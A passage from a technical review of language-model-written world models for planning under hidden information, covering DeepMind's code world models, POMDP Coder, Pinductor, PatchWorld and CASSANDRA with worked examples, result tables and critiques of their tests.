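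The convention also leaves the odds untested. Lehrach and colleagues list the distribution over chance outcomes among the program's functions, but the interface in their appendix has no function that returns probabilities. Their random-play test picks chance moves uniformly from the list of legal ones. Two dice give 21 distinct rolls, so a backgammon program that listed each roll once and drew from the list this way would produce a double six 1 time in 21 instead of 1 in 36 and still pass every exact-match test.

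Backgammon is the only one of the five fully visible games that uses dice. The programs written for it predicted 99.93% of test transitions correctly, but an agent that planned with them won 15 games and lost 185 against an agent that used the same planner with the true game code. Lehrach and colleagues describe the two agents as similarly good in all five games, which fits their detailed results for the other four but not for backgammon. The cause could be wrong odds for the dice or rare errors in the rules, and the accuracy figure does not rule out wrong odds.

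### Guessing the hidden cards

In a poker game with three cards, a Jack, a Queen and a King, you and an opponent each put in one chip and receive one card. You hold the Queen. The opponent bets another chip, and you can fold or call. To plan, you need a complete state, including the opponent's card, but you can't see that card.

Lehrach and colleagues have the language model write an inference function to fill the gap. In the version they preferred, the function returns a *hidden history*, a full list of moves by all players, including chance, that could have led to what you have seen. For this hand it might look like this:

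```python
def resample_history(seen, me):
    others = [c for c in ["Jack", "Queen", "King"] if c != seen["card"]]
    return ["deal " + seen["card"],            # to you
            "deal " + random.choice(others),   # to the opponent
            "bet"]
```

To test the function, the software replays the returned moves through the game program, starting from the initial state. At each of your turns, it compares the observation the program produces with the one in the log, and your move in the returned history with the one you actually made. A history would fail if it had the opponent checking, because the log shows a bet. The software sends failures back to the language model, as it does for the transition function.

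The second version skips the moves and returns a *hidden state* directly. Its test is weaker because it regenerates only the latest observation. In Quadranto, one of the invented games, two players chase each other on a 4 by 4 grid, and each sees only which quarter the other is in. If the opponent has just stepped from the bottom right quarter into the bottom left, it must be in the column next to the border between the two. A function that looks only at the latest observation may place the opponent in the far column, which it could not have reached in one move, and still pass the test.

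The two versions' scores therefore aren't comparable. In Gin rummy, guessed states passed 95% of held-out tests and guessed histories passed 54%, but the test for guessed states is much easier. In Quadranto, both versions scored about 99%. An agent using guessed histories beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 166 games to 26, while one using guessed states won by 95 to 94. But against the true game code, the agent using guessed states did slightly better, so the playing results don't settle which version is better.

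### Planning with the guesses

The planner is Information Set Monte Carlo tree search. An information set is a group of states that look the same to the player whose turn it is. In the poker hand, "the opponent has the Jack" and "the opponent has the King" belong to one information set.

Each simulation begins with a call to the inference function, which might return the Jack. The planner replays the moves to get a complete state, then searches from there as if all the cards were visible. The next simulation might start from the King, but the planner keeps one set of averages for the whole information set. If it kept separate averages, it would call against the Jack and fold against the King, which the player can't do without knowing which card the opponent holds.

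The planner runs 1,000 simulations before each move. When the search reaches a new position, the planner estimates its value by playing ten random games to the end. For generalised tic-tac-toe and Bargaining, it instead uses a scoring function that the language model wrote.

Calling wins two chips against the Jack and loses two against the King, while folding always loses one. If the inference function returns the two cards equally often, calling breaks even on average, so the planner calls.

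Inference code that passed every test in training can still fail in a new position, so during play the software tries up to ten times to get a history that reproduces the latest observation. If the search itself fails, the agent plays a random legal move.

Lehrach and colleagues also tried to avoid inference during play. They used PPO to train a neural network with memory on millions of moves played inside the written program. The network then chose moves from the observations alone. With programs learned from 100 logged games, it beat Gemini in Bargaining and Quadranto and roughly tied with it in Leduc poker and Hand of War. However, anything the network has learned about the opponent's cards is stored in its weights, which people can't read.

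### Learning with the cards face up or face down

In *open-deck* learning, the training logs include everything afterwards, even every player's cards and the outcomes of chance events, so the software can test the transition function on complete states. Carter Wendelken, one of the DeepMind researchers, compared this to teaching someone a game with the cards face up, in the talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Code World Models and AutoHarness for LLM Agents* (2026). The cards are face down once real play begins. POMDP Coder, covered in the next section, also relies on access to hidden information afterwards.

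In *closed-deck* learning, nobody reveals the hidden cards. The logs contain only one player's observations and moves, so the software can't run the tests that need complete states. Instead, the inference function turns the observations into a history, the game program turns that history back into observations, and the software checks that these match the originals. It also replays finished games to check the final reward, and has random players play the game to the end to catch crashes.

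Lehrach and colleagues call this pair of functions an autoencoder. The term usually refers to two neural networks, one that compresses an input into an internal representation and another that rebuilds the input from it. Here the internal representation is a list of moves. Such a pair can reproduce the observations without modelling any game if the first function encodes them in made-up moves and the second decodes them. The researchers rely on the written rules and the required interface to steer the language model away from such solutions.

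The method also gives some information about the likelihood of the observations, o. Suppose that h̃ is a sampled history that passes the tests. Then

p(o) = Σ_h p(o | h) p(h) ≥ p(o | h̃) p(h̃) = p(h̃)

The sum covers all histories, and each term is at least zero, so the whole sum is at least as large as any one term. The last step holds because h̃ reproduces the observations exactly, which makes p(o | h̃) equal to 1. So the probability of any valid history is a lower bound on the likelihood. (The October 2025 version of the paper prints the inequality sign the wrong way round.)

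In the poker hand, the probability of dealing you the Queen and the opponent the Jack is 1/6. If the opponent bets at random half the time, the history where they hold the Jack and bet has probability 1/12. The history where they hold the King and bet also has probability 1/12, so the true likelihood of what you observe is 1/6. Either history alone gives a valid but loose lower bound on that likelihood.

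The repair loop counts passed tests and doesn't use this bound, so a program that explains the log with a few likely chance events gets no advantage over one that needs many unlikely ones. A score based on the bound would favour the first program and might discourage needlessly complicated hidden states.

### How accurate the programs are

Lehrach and colleagues measured accuracy on 100 new games in which some players moved at random and others used a planner with the true rules. Leduc poker uses a six-card deck and one shared face-up card. In Bargaining, players divide a pool of items that each player values differently. Hand of War is an invented card game about capturing the opponent's cards.

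| Game | Transitions correct, open deck | Inference tests passed, open deck | Inference tests passed, closed deck | Model calls, open / closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 23 / 88 |
| Leduc poker | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 4 / 9 |
| Quadranto | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 6 / 99 |
| Hand of War | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 144 / 338 |
| Gin rummy | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 500 / 500 |

Among the four games that worked with an open deck, results worsen most for bargaining when the deck is closed. This may be because the description given to the language model consists of general negotiation advice, such as opening with a low offer and being ready to walk away. It doesn't mention the pool, the private values or the limit of ten offers. With an open deck, the language model could infer these from the complete states in the log, but with a closed deck it had to guess some of them.

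Gin rummy used up all 500 calls in both settings. The researchers attribute this to its scoring, in which the player who ends the round declares sets of cards, the opponent may add leftover cards to those sets, and the two then compare what remains. The main text reports a transition accuracy of 84% in training and 79% on new games, but the table beside it lists 78% and 75% for programs with history inference. An appendix table lists 89% and 82% for programs with state inference.

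Inference functions are hard for weaker language models to write. Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, had models write similar programs in a single attempt, with no repairs. On three games with hidden information, GPT-4o passed 14% of the inference tests, and the best version of a 3-billion-parameter model passed 5.3%. The small model often left the function empty or had it return the last move, sometimes adding a comment that the real logic was too difficult.

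Their version of the test can also miss a program that wrongly shows a player the opponent's card, because it compares two observations from the same written program. Showing the card even makes the test easier to pass, since the inference function only has to copy it. Lehrach and colleagues compare against observations from the true game, which catches this error.

### Playing strength

Lehrach and colleagues report that the DeepMind agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of the ten games. These results are weaker evidence about planning than they seem, because an illegal move forfeits the game and Gemini did not receive a list of legal moves. Gemini forfeited all 200 games of backgammon and 189 of 200 games of generalised chess. Connect Four is better evidence because the agent won all 200 games and only three were forfeits. The DeepMind group later built a separate system, AutoHarness,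 that writes code only to check whether a language model's proposed move is legal.

The next table covers four of the games with hidden information. It combines the results of 100 games going first and 100 going second. The opponent with the true code used the same planner and a correct inference function.

| Game | Gemini, open deck | Gemini, closed deck | True code, open deck | True code, closed deck |
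|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining (average points) | 8.85 to 4.02 | 7.05 to 6.47 | 7.76 to 5.35 | 6.92 to 6.00 |
| Leduc poker (average chips) | +0.8 | +0.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Quadranto (won to lost) | 166 to 26 | 140 to 48 | 17 to 10 | 21 to 14 |
| Hand of War (won to lost) | 68 to 118 | 95 to 67 | 51 to 133 | 78 to 97 |

The clearest success is Quadranto, where most games against the true code were draws and the written program remained competitive even when it had learned with a closed deck. The Leduc results vary too much from game to game to support a firm conclusion. In Bargaining, the agent outscored the true code, but it had a written scoring function for new positions and its opponent did not.

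In Hand of War, the agent unexpectedly played better after learning from less information. Lehrach and colleagues suggest that the language model could choose a simpler state when it did not have to match the real one. The forfeits partly support this, since the open-deck agent forfeited 50 of its 200 games against Gemini and the closed-deck agent forfeited none.

The Gin rummy scores don't measure skill, because each average equals the difference between the two players' forfeit rates multiplied by 123 points, apparently the penalty for a forfeit. With an open deck, the agent averaged about +122 against Gemini because Gemini forfeited nearly every game, and about −116 against the true code because the agent forfeited 94% of the time. With a closed deck, the agent averaged −17 against Gemini, so the claim that it still beats or matches Gemini doesn't hold for this game.

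### Possible hands and probable hands

An inference function that always guesses that the opponent holds the Jack passes every test on the poker hand, as does one that always guesses the King, because both histories reproduce what you saw. The tests check whether a guess is possible, but they don't check how often the function should make it.

The planner's averages depend on those frequencies. Suppose the opponent always bets with the King and bluffs with the Jack one time in five. After a bet, the probability of the King is 1 / (1 + 0.2), or 5/6. Calling loses 1.33 chips on average and folding loses 1, so folding is better. A planner that samples the two cards equally often will call, and one that always samples the Jack will estimate an even higher value for calling.

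Fixing this example would require modelling how the opponent plays, as well as the rules. Better tests alone would not be enough, because Lehrach and colleagues define the correct belief by assuming that opponents choose at random among their legal moves. Under that assumption, a bet reveals nothing about the card, so 50:50 is the right answer.

The weights can also be wrong when they depend only on the deal. Leduc poker has two Jacks, two Queens and two Kings. If you hold a King, the opponent has the other one with probability 1/5, but a function that picks one of the three ranks at random would return a King with probability 1/3.

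Lehrach and colleagues acknowledge that their samples may have the wrong distribution. They argue that knowing which states are possible is very informative, because in most games the observations rule out nearly all of them. This argument is reasonable for Quadranto, where a quarter of the grid has four squares. It is less convincing for Gin rummy, where the opponent could hold any of a vast number of hands, or for poker, where good play depends heavily on the odds. POMDP Coder and Pinductor, which the next section covers, keep explicit beliefs about the hidden state instead.

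A history can pass the test in the paper's appendix and still be impossible, because the test replays each move without checking that it is legal. For example, one of the sample Bargaining programs lists possible deals, and in nearly all of them a player's values for the whole pool add up to 10 points. The program's inference function draws each of the opponent's three values at random from 0 to 10 instead of using this list. For a pool with one item of the first kind and two of each of the others, only 21 of the 1,331 possible draws give a total of 10 points, so more than 98% of the guesses break the pattern. None of them fails a test, because a player never observes the opponent's values. The open-deck Bargaining programs scored 1.00 for inference.

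Testing on random games can miss errors in inference code, just as it missed the tiebreak rule. Aguilar Martín shows this with Beacon, a game built for the purpose. Each player has a secret type, 0 or 1, which determines the only safe move at each step. After eight safe moves each, the players guess each other's type. Two random players get that far on average once in 65,536 games. Aguilar Martín wrote an inference function that reverses the type in the final round only. It passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, but an agent using it lost all 1,200 games against an agent using the correct function. Replacing one of the random games with a game between competent players exposed the error.

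The risk of missing a situation is lower in small games. The three-card poker game, known as Kuhn poker, has only 12 situations that a player can distinguish, and Aguilar Martín calculates that the probability of 80 random games missing any of them is at most 0.3%. Leduc poker has 576 such situations, and covering them all reliably would take about 27,000 games. The DeepMind system uses five games to repair its programs. For most situations the language model must therefore rely on the written rules, and the high scores on new games suggest that this usually works when the rules are simple.

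### What the variable names mean

With an open deck, the tests compare whole states field by field. In the Bargaining program, the variable `player_1_values` must therefore hold the same numbers as the field of that name in the true game, at least for the recorded games, so a reader can trust the name to that extent.

With a closed deck, the language model chooses the hidden variables, and the tests check them only through their effects on one player's observations and rewards. Renaming every hidden variable would not change the test results, and neither would replacing the hidden state with a different one that produced the same observations. Either program could predict well, but a reader would be wrong to treat its variables as facts about the game.

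The sample closed-deck Bargaining program also has a `player_1_values`, and the name fits its use, since the reward function multiplies player 1's items by these numbers. But the numbers are invented. The program makes up 20 deals with values from 0 to 6, although real values go up to 10. Whenever the planner needs the opponent's values, the inference function returns 3, 3 and 4, with the comment "Assume fixed opponent values for reproducibility". Someone who inspected the planner's state during a game would see three plausible numbers that give no information about the opponent's real values.

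This code is easy to trace, and an attentive reader would spot the constant at once, but editing the code is riskier than reading it. Someone who learned that opponents tend to value the first item highly might change the list of deals in either sample program to match. The edit would affect games that the program deals itself, but not the agent's guesses about a real opponent, because neither inference function reads the list.

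## Programs that track a belief about what is hidden: POMDP Coder, Pinductor and PatchWorld

DeepMind's inference functions return possible hidden cards, but nothing checks whether each guess comes up as often as it should. POMDP Coder and Pinductor have a language model write the probabilities into the program, and a standard algorithm then computes the belief. A person supplies the list of hidden variables for both systems, whereas an older system automatically determined when it needed a hidden variable.

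*Combining Functional and Automata Synthesis to Discover Causal Reactive Programs* (Das, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2023) introduces AutumnSynth, which recovers the source code of small grid-based games from recordings of play. For each event, AutumnSynth first looks for a rule that explains it from what is visible. If it finds none, it searches for an automaton, a machine with a few numbered states, whose current state explains the event.

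The first search fails on the door that opens on every third push, because the visible facts are the same before each push. The second search could find an automaton that moves from 0 to 1 to 2 and opens the door as it returns to 0. The automaton's state would become an integer variable in the program. AutumnSynth recovered 27 of the 30 programs in its own benchmark and 21 of 27 from a third-party collection.

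### Four short programs

*LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025) splits a POMDP into four programs, one each for the initial state, the transition function, the observation function and the reward. Its system, POMDP Coder, has a language model write each program in Pyro, a Python library that lets code draw random values from named distributions.

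Their running example is the Tiger problem. One of two doors hides a tiger and the other a treasure, and the agent can listen before it opens one. The observation program, slightly simplified, looks like this:

```python
def observe(state, action):
    if action != LISTEN:
        return NONE
    correct = pyro.sample("listen_correct", Bernoulli(0.85))
    if correct:
        return state.tiger_location
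    return other_side(state.tiger_location)
```

The language model also gets ten human demonstrations. The software scores each program by *coverage*, the share of logged outcomes that the program gives a probability above zero. It estimates coverage by running the program repeatedly and checking whether each logged outcome ever comes up. The language model then sees logged outcomes that its program never produced, alongside samples of what it did produce, and rewrites the code. This continues until coverage is complete or the system has made 25 repairs.

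Like the DeepMind tests, coverage only checks what is possible. In the Tiger problem, a listening accuracy of 0.5 gets the same coverage as 0.85 because both allow either sound, even though listening would be useless at 0.5. The language model can estimate a better figure from the examples in its prompt, but the score won't correct a bad estimate. Curtis and colleagues tried scores that compare whole distributions, but found that they led to more overfitting and were harder for the language model to interpret. They acknowledge that coverage indirectly rewards distributions that are too broad.

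### One belief update

Suppose a robot knows that an apple is on one of three cabinets, A, B or C, each with probability 1/3. Its detector reports an apple on 80% of looks at the right cabinet and on 10% of looks at a wrong one. The robot looks at A, and the detector reports nothing. The robot then looks at B, and the detector reports an apple.

| | Apple on A | Apple on B | Apple on C |
|---|---|---|---|
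| Belief at the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Probability of no report at A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Belief after the first look | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Probability of a report at B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.010 | 0.360 | 0.045 |
| Belief after the second look | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.11 |

The apple doesn't move, so the transition function doesn't change the belief. The initial-state program gives the starting probabilities of one third, and the observation program gives the detector's error rates.

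If the observation program treated the detector as perfect, the first look would reduce the probability of A to zero. No later observation could raise it again, because every update multiplies the old probability. A robot whose detector had missed the apple on A would keep searching the other two cabinets.

POMDP Coder approximates this calculation with a particle filter, which represents the belief as a set of guessed states called particles. The filter updates each particle with the transition program and favours those that fit the new observation. For the grid worlds and the robot, Curtis and colleagues started with only 10 particles. If the filter draws 10 particles from the belief after the first look, the probability that none of them has the apple on A is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The filter can therefore lose a real possibility by chance, although the software can draw replacement particles.

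The planner searches over beliefs instead of states. It tries an action and a possible observation, updates the belief, and continues from there. It prefers paths that earn reward and depend on likely observations. In the robot experiments, it also prefers paths that reduce the uncertainty in the belief.

### Results when the hidden states are known afterwards

Curtis and colleagues tested POMDP Coder on two classic problems, Tiger and RockSample, and on five tasks in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. The MiniGrid tasks ranged from crossing an empty room to finding a key and unlocking a door. The researchers modified these tasks so that the language model could not simply recall them.

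POMDP Coder matched or beat every learned alternative over five runs of ten episodes per task. These alternatives included a language model that chose each action directly and a model built from tables of frequency counts. Both the demonstrations and the agent's own experience mattered. Without its own experience, the agent walked into lava, whose effect the demonstrations had not shown. Without demonstrations, it rarely discovered what the key was for.

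The rules of movement were easy to learn, with full coverage on every task, but the initial state was harder. For the locked-door task, the initial-state program covered 88% of the training data and only 24% of the held-out data, even after the language model had written an average of 19 candidates.

In the robot experiments, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot with an arm searched for an apple. In a small room the apple was always on one of three cabinets, and in a lobby with more than twenty pieces of furniture it was on one of five round tables. From ten demonstrations in each setting, the language model wrote an initial-state program that put the apple on the right type of furniture without copying exact positions.

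The baseline was a hand-written program that treated every location as equally likely. With it, the robot succeeded in all ten runs in the small room, with an average reward of 0.68, and in eight of ten in the lobby, with an average reward of 0.40. A success after t steps earns 0.98^t, so 0.68 corresponds to about 19 steps. Curtis and colleagues report that the learned program made the search more accurate and efficient, though in the small room, where the baseline never failed, the improvement could only have been in speed.

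All of these results rely on hindsight, because the log has to contain the true state at every step, as in DeepMind's open-deck learning. That is easy when the task is to find an apple that stays still, because finding it reveals where it was all along. For other tasks outside a simulator, somebody would have to label the states, explore the whole area afterwards or install external cameras.

### Pinductor: scoring a program by its own beliefs

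*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement with a system called Pinductor, which learns from actions, observations, rewards and the signal that an episode has ended. A person still lists the fields of the hidden state, such as a grid, a position and a carried object, but the language model is never given their values. DeepMind's closed-deck learning also works without access to hidden states, but it requires a guessed history to reproduce the observations exactly, whereas Pinductor accepts approximate matches.

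To score a candidate, the software draws particles from the candidate's initial-state program, moves them through its transition program using the recorded actions, and predicts the agent's observation from each one. It then weights each particle by exp(−d/κ), where d is the distance between the predicted and real observations, and a smaller κ makes the comparison stricter.

In MiniGrid the agent sees a 3 by 3 square that includes itself, which leaves eight cells to compare. With the paper's settings, the weight is roughly the fraction of cells predicted correctly, raised to the power 15. A particle that gets all eight cells right has a weight of 1. With seven correct, the weight falls to 0.135, and with four it is about 0.00003. Predicting the wrong direction or carried object reduces the weight further.

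The weighted particles form the belief b_t, and the candidate's score is, apart from a constant,

score = average over episodes of Σ_t E_{s ~ b_t}[ −d(ô(s), o_t) / κ ]

Here ô(s) is the observation predicted from state s, and o_t is the real one. A program scores well if the observations it predicts from its own beliefs match what the agent saw. The language model gets this score, the worst mispredictions, and situations in which earlier candidates disagree about the next state.

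Six and colleagues point out that the score does not estimate the likelihood of the log. The belief in the formula already accounts for the new observation, so a program is penalized little for guesses that the observation rules out. With many particles and a strict comparison, a program that gives a stiff door a 0.5 probability of opening would score almost the same as one that gives the correct 0.8, because both always have some particles that match. The experiments don't show whether this matters. In the MiniGrid variants that the paper calls stochastic, the layouts and starting positions vary more between episodes, but the paper doesn't describe the rules for moving as random.

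### How closely Pinductor matches a system that sees the states

In the comparison, both systems used the same language model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, and the same demonstrations. Each figure below is an average reward over 30 episodes, with the percentage of wins in brackets. The "true programs" are correct hand-written models run with Pinductor's filter and planner. In Block, a gripper sorts six blocks in three columns and sees only the column it is in.

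| Task | True programs | POMDP Coder | Pinductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random corner | 0.68 (93%) | 0.60 (80%) | 0.58 (83%) |
| Lava | 0.56 (90%) | 0.60 (90%) | 0.59 (83%) |
| Locked door | 0.75 (100%) | 0.40 (70%) | 0.36 (53%) |
| Four rooms | 0.38 (80%) | 0.28 (60%) | 0.43 (80%) |
| Block | 0.26 (97%) | 0.35 (100%) | 0.16 (60%) |
| MineSweeper, 4 by 4 | 0.76 (60%) | 0.72 (67%) | 0.68 (67%) |

POMDP Coder and Pinductor perform similarly on most tasks, given how much results vary between runs. Block is the clear exception. Missing labels can't explain the whole gap there, because even the true programs scored below POMDP Coder when they ran in Pinductor's filter.

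Much of Pinductor's success came from repair. With a single draft and no repair, it won 8% of Lava episodes and 5% of Four rooms episodes, compared with 83% and 80% for the full system. Pinductor practised for only three episodes, while DreamerV3, a neural world model that started from the same demonstrations, practised for 1,000. DreamerV3 did better than Pinductor on the locked door (0.62) but worse on Lava (0.26).

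The Block result has an unusually precise explanation. The game has 423,360 combinations of state and action, and Six and colleagues compared the learned programs with the true game on all of them. Every wrong program had the same error, in what happens when the gripper tries to move past the end of the row. In Python, the two rules for a leftward move might look like this:

```python
column = max(column - 1, 0)   # true game: the gripper stays put
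column = (column - 1) % 3     # wrong program: it wraps around
```

None of the 780 demonstration steps pushed the gripper past an end, so both rules fit the log equally well. In the 19 episodes played with an exact program, the average reward was 0.257, almost the same as for the true programs. In the other 11 it was zero, because the planner kept trying to use a shortcut that didn't exist. New experience didn't reliably remove the error. Three runs began with a correct program and acquired the error during later repairs, and only one of them got rid of it.

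### What the language model fills in from names

When the log doesn't determine a rule, the language model relies on prior knowledge, including the usual meanings of words. In the Lava task, stepping on lava ends the episode without a reward. The paper prints a sample program from each system, and in both programs the agent can't enter lava. POMDP Coder's version came with the explanation "Lava acts as a hard barrier, matching the 'wall of lava' description", but "wall" in that description only meant a line of lava squares.

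Five of Pinductor's ten final Lava programs contained this false rule, yet they still averaged 0.46, compared with 0.51 for the exact ones. An agent avoids lava whether its program treats it as deadly or solid, so the error rarely affects its choices. The error would matter if the floor were slippery, because a planner with the false rule would treat walking right beside the lava as safe.

Six and colleagues tested this dependence by replacing the names of the environment and its objects with less informative labels. Pinductor's rewards fell across the environments. POMDP Coder's fell less and in some cases rose, possibly because its logged states supply information that doesn't depend on names, and because the new labels removed a misleading name. The relabelling didn't fully hide the source of the environments, since the language model still named MiniGrid in 48 of Pinductor's 50 runs.

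Removing the written description while keeping the names also lowered Pinductor's reward, from 0.58 to 0.38 on the random corner, from 0.43 to 0.13 on Four rooms, from 0.36 to 0.24 on the locked door, and from 0.59 to zero on Lava. These figures come from only three runs per task. On Block, however, giving the program's classes generic names had no detectable effect, so the names that matter are probably those that convey facts about the world.

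The language model also has to be good enough to use such clues. With Qwen3 14B, a much smaller model, Pinductor won 10% of Lava episodes and none of the episodes with the locked door. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well as Qwen 3.6 Plus on both tasks, which suggests that the model needs to reach a threshold of ability, more than that results improve steadily with better models.

### Limits on size and on continuous values

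A correct program helps little if the filter can't represent the belief. In MineSweeper, a 4 by 4 board has 120 possible arrangements of mines. Pinductor tracks them with 80 particles, and 80 random guesses have about a 49% chance of including the true arrangement. A 6 by 6 board has about 1.9 million arrangements, which reduces that chance to 0.004%. Even the true programs won only 3% of games at that size and none at 8 by 8. The planner could also look only one or two moves ahead, so better filtering alone might not be enough.

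Neither POMDP Coder nor Pinductor handles continuous quantities well. POMDP Coder assumes discrete states, actions and observations. Pyro can describe continuous distributions, but even the true program would fail a coverage test on them, because a random draw almost never equals a measured value exactly. Pinductor's distance avoids that problem, but both systems did poorly in preliminary tests on CartPole, a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart. Some of the candidate programs contained sensible equations of motion, which suggests that the difficulty was in fitting the parameters.

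### PatchWorld: a running record for worlds made of text

*PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to text-based environments, such as simulated households, a web shop and the word game Wordle. What the authors call a belief is a single record of presumed facts, not a probability distribution. For example, a program can record that a drawer is closed, but not that there is a 30% chance of an apple inside.

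Each program works in a cycle. For example, when the agent opens a drawer, `predict_belief` marks the drawer as open, and `readout_observation` writes the predicted reply as a sentence. When the real reply arrives, `correct_belief` uses it to add the drawer's contents to the record.

PatchWorld learns only from recorded text and actions. It selects up to 60 examples that show each type of action both working and failing, and a language model writes a program from them. The software replays separate validation recordings and returns up to 16 failures with a diagnosis. It accepts a new version only if errors fall across the whole validation set, which rules out repairs that fix the displayed failures but cause worse ones elsewhere. With Qwen3-Coder-480B, repairs removed 79% of the errors, but none of the seven programs became error-free.

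Bai and colleagues measured prediction with Token F1, which scores the word overlap between the predicted and real replies from 0 to 1. To measure planning, they had a language model propose actions, used each world model to predict the reply to each action, and had a language model choose one. The table shows averages over seven environments. "Adapted" systems had to learn without the hidden states or rules they normally receive.

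| World model | Token F1 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.4% |
| Language model predicts the reply | 0.64 | 75.7% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.85 | 63.5% |
| WorldCoder | 0.63 | 64.4% |
| PoE-World | 0.63 | 69.3% |
| DeepMind's method, adapted | 0.29 | 69.3% |
| POMDP Coder, adapted | 0.50 | 74.5% |
| PatchWorld-Simple | 0.57 | 76.4% |
| PatchWorld-Residual | 0.69 | 72.9% |

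PatchWorld-Simple completed the most tasks and made its predictions without calling a language model, while the language-model predictor used about 64,000 tokens per task. But its lead over the agent without a world model depends on one environment, Maze. Every Maze score is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests there were only six test mazes. PatchWorld-Simple solved all of them, and the agent without a world model solved five. If Maze is left out, the agent without a world model is slightly ahead, by 72.9% to 72.4%. In the household environment AlfWorld, adding PatchWorld-Simple reduced the success rate from 17.5% to 6.0%.

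PatchWorld-Residual adds a table of replies memorised from the training data, and uses the program when the table has no entry. This brought the wording of predictions closer to the true replies but reduced success. Closer wording doesn't always lead to better decisions, because a prediction can share most of its words with the true reply and still miss the difference between a useful action and a useless one. The mismatch between wording and success is greater for the fine-tuned language model.

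Keeping a record didn't make scores drop less on longer predictions, either. When the programs had to continue from their own predicted replies for five steps, PatchWorld-Simple's score fell from 0.56 to 0.40, while WorldCoder's fell only from 0.63 to 0.57.

### Reading a hidden state

POMDP Coder's programs are easier to read and edit than weighted experts. The 0.85 in the Tiger program is the probability that listening gives the right answer, and anyone with logged states can check it by counting. Changing it to 0.95 predictably raises the agent's confidence in the tiger's location after two matching sounds from 97.0% to 99.7%. In Pinductor, part of the uncertainty lies outside the program. When an observation doesn't match a state, the filter keeps the state with a lower weight, though a reader might expect the state to be ruled out.

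Without logged states, even a clearly named probability can be ambiguous. If listening is right 85% of the time, two sounds in a row agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%. An accuracy of 15% gives the same figure, so you can't tell from the sounds alone whether a noise on the left means the tiger is on the left or on the right. The rewards for opening doors would resolve the ambiguity, but except in MineSweeper, Pinductor leaves rewards out of its score and uses them only in its feedback to the language model. If the language model chooses 0.85, it may do so because the probability is named `listen_correct`.

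The printed code for PatchWorld's household program creates the record fields `hypotheses` and `hidden_state` empty and never fills them, so despite their names they hold no beliefs about what the program hasn't seen. According to a comment, they are there "to satisfy validator". The function that writes the expected reply is also limited. It uses a generic success message, described in the comments as being "for simplicity", and when the agent arrives somewhere, the function names the place without listing any of the objects there.

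## Code for the fixed rules, neural networks for the random variables: CASSANDRA

All the systems so far compute their predictions with code, even when a separate algorithm fits weights or tracks a belief. CASSANDRA, which the company Skyfall AI and university co-authors published in January 2026, uses small neural networks for the random part of the prediction. It is meant for settings such as businesses. In a coffee shop, for example, the manager sets tomorrow's price, but the number of customers and the takings vary.

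The researchers split each day's state into deterministic variables, s, and stochastic variables, x. If s′ and x′ are the next day's values and a is the action, the model is

p(s′, x′ | s, x, a) = p_code(s′ | s, x, a) × Π_v p_v(x′_v | x′_parents(v), s′, s, x, a)

The first factor is 1 for the state the code computes and 0 for every other state. The product covers the stochastic variables, and each variable v has its own network. That network takes as input the old state, the action, the new deterministic values and the new values of v's *parents*, which are the variables with an arrow into v in a causal graph. The graph has no loops, so the software can always sample each parent before its children.

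If two random variables had no parents, chance variation in one on a given day would be independent of chance variation in the other. Khan and colleagues make this assumption in OneLife.

### Three kinds of function

The deterministic part consists of many short functions. For a coffee shop they might look like this:

```python
def price_is_valid(state, action):     # precondition
    return action["price"] > 0

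def set_price(state, action):          # action
    return {"price": action["price"]}

def next_day(state):                   # dynamics
    return {"day": state["day"] + 1}
```

A precondition tests whether an action is possible. An action function returns the changes the action makes, and the dynamics function returns the changes that happen whatever the action is. The dynamics function therefore runs even if a precondition blocks the action.

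GPT-4.1-mini writes the first version of the code from the game's manual alone. The software tests it on 300 recorded transitions, half of them with actions that failed, because failed actions reveal missing preconditions. After each wrong prediction, the language model receives the type of error, such as a precondition that is too strict, and proposes three repairs. Each repair adds, removes or replaces a single function. The software picks the repair that helps most on that transition, and keeps it only if it also improves the average over 300 validation transitions.

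On a theme-park game described below, repair raised accuracy from 0.859 to 0.945 in predicting whether an action would succeed. A version of WorldCoder, which rewrites one large program, reached 0.905.

The published scoring rule is less suited to getting numbers exactly right. It gives full marks to any numerical prediction that is at least as close to the truth as predicting no change. Suppose the park's total excitement rises from 10 to 14 and the code predicts 17. The code is off by 3, while predicting no change would be off by 4, so 17 gets full marks. A repair that predicts exactly 14 scores no better, and the software rejects it unless it also raises the score elsewhere.

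### Choosing the arrows

The language model first puts the variables in a plausible order of calculation, then chooses parents for each variable from those earlier in the order. The software generates several graphs this way and improves them by simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result early on, so that it doesn't get stuck. Each change adds, removes or reverses an arrow. The search tries to maximise

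score = fit to the data − 10 × (arrows / variables²) + 100 × log p("yes")

The last term is the language-model prior. The software prompts the language model to judge whether the proposed dependencies are plausible, and uses the probability the model assigns to "yes".

The language model's prior dominates the score. With the coffee shop's eight variables, the penalty for an extra arrow is 10/64, or about 0.16 points. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the graph loses 9.5 points. The researchers describe the prior as a nearly hard constraint, so the data mostly affect the ranking among graphs that the language model already rates as plausible.

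A constraint like this is useful because data often can't determine an arrow's direction. If satisfaction and customer numbers rise together, a model that samples satisfaction first can fit as well as one that samples customer numbers first.

The language model could also be recalling a published answer. *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024) reports that language models tend to memorise frequent patterns from their training data. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) compared its method with one that relies more on the language model's knowledge. The two methods' results were closer on a standard benchmark, whose graph was probably in the training data, than on a dataset whose graph probably wasn't.

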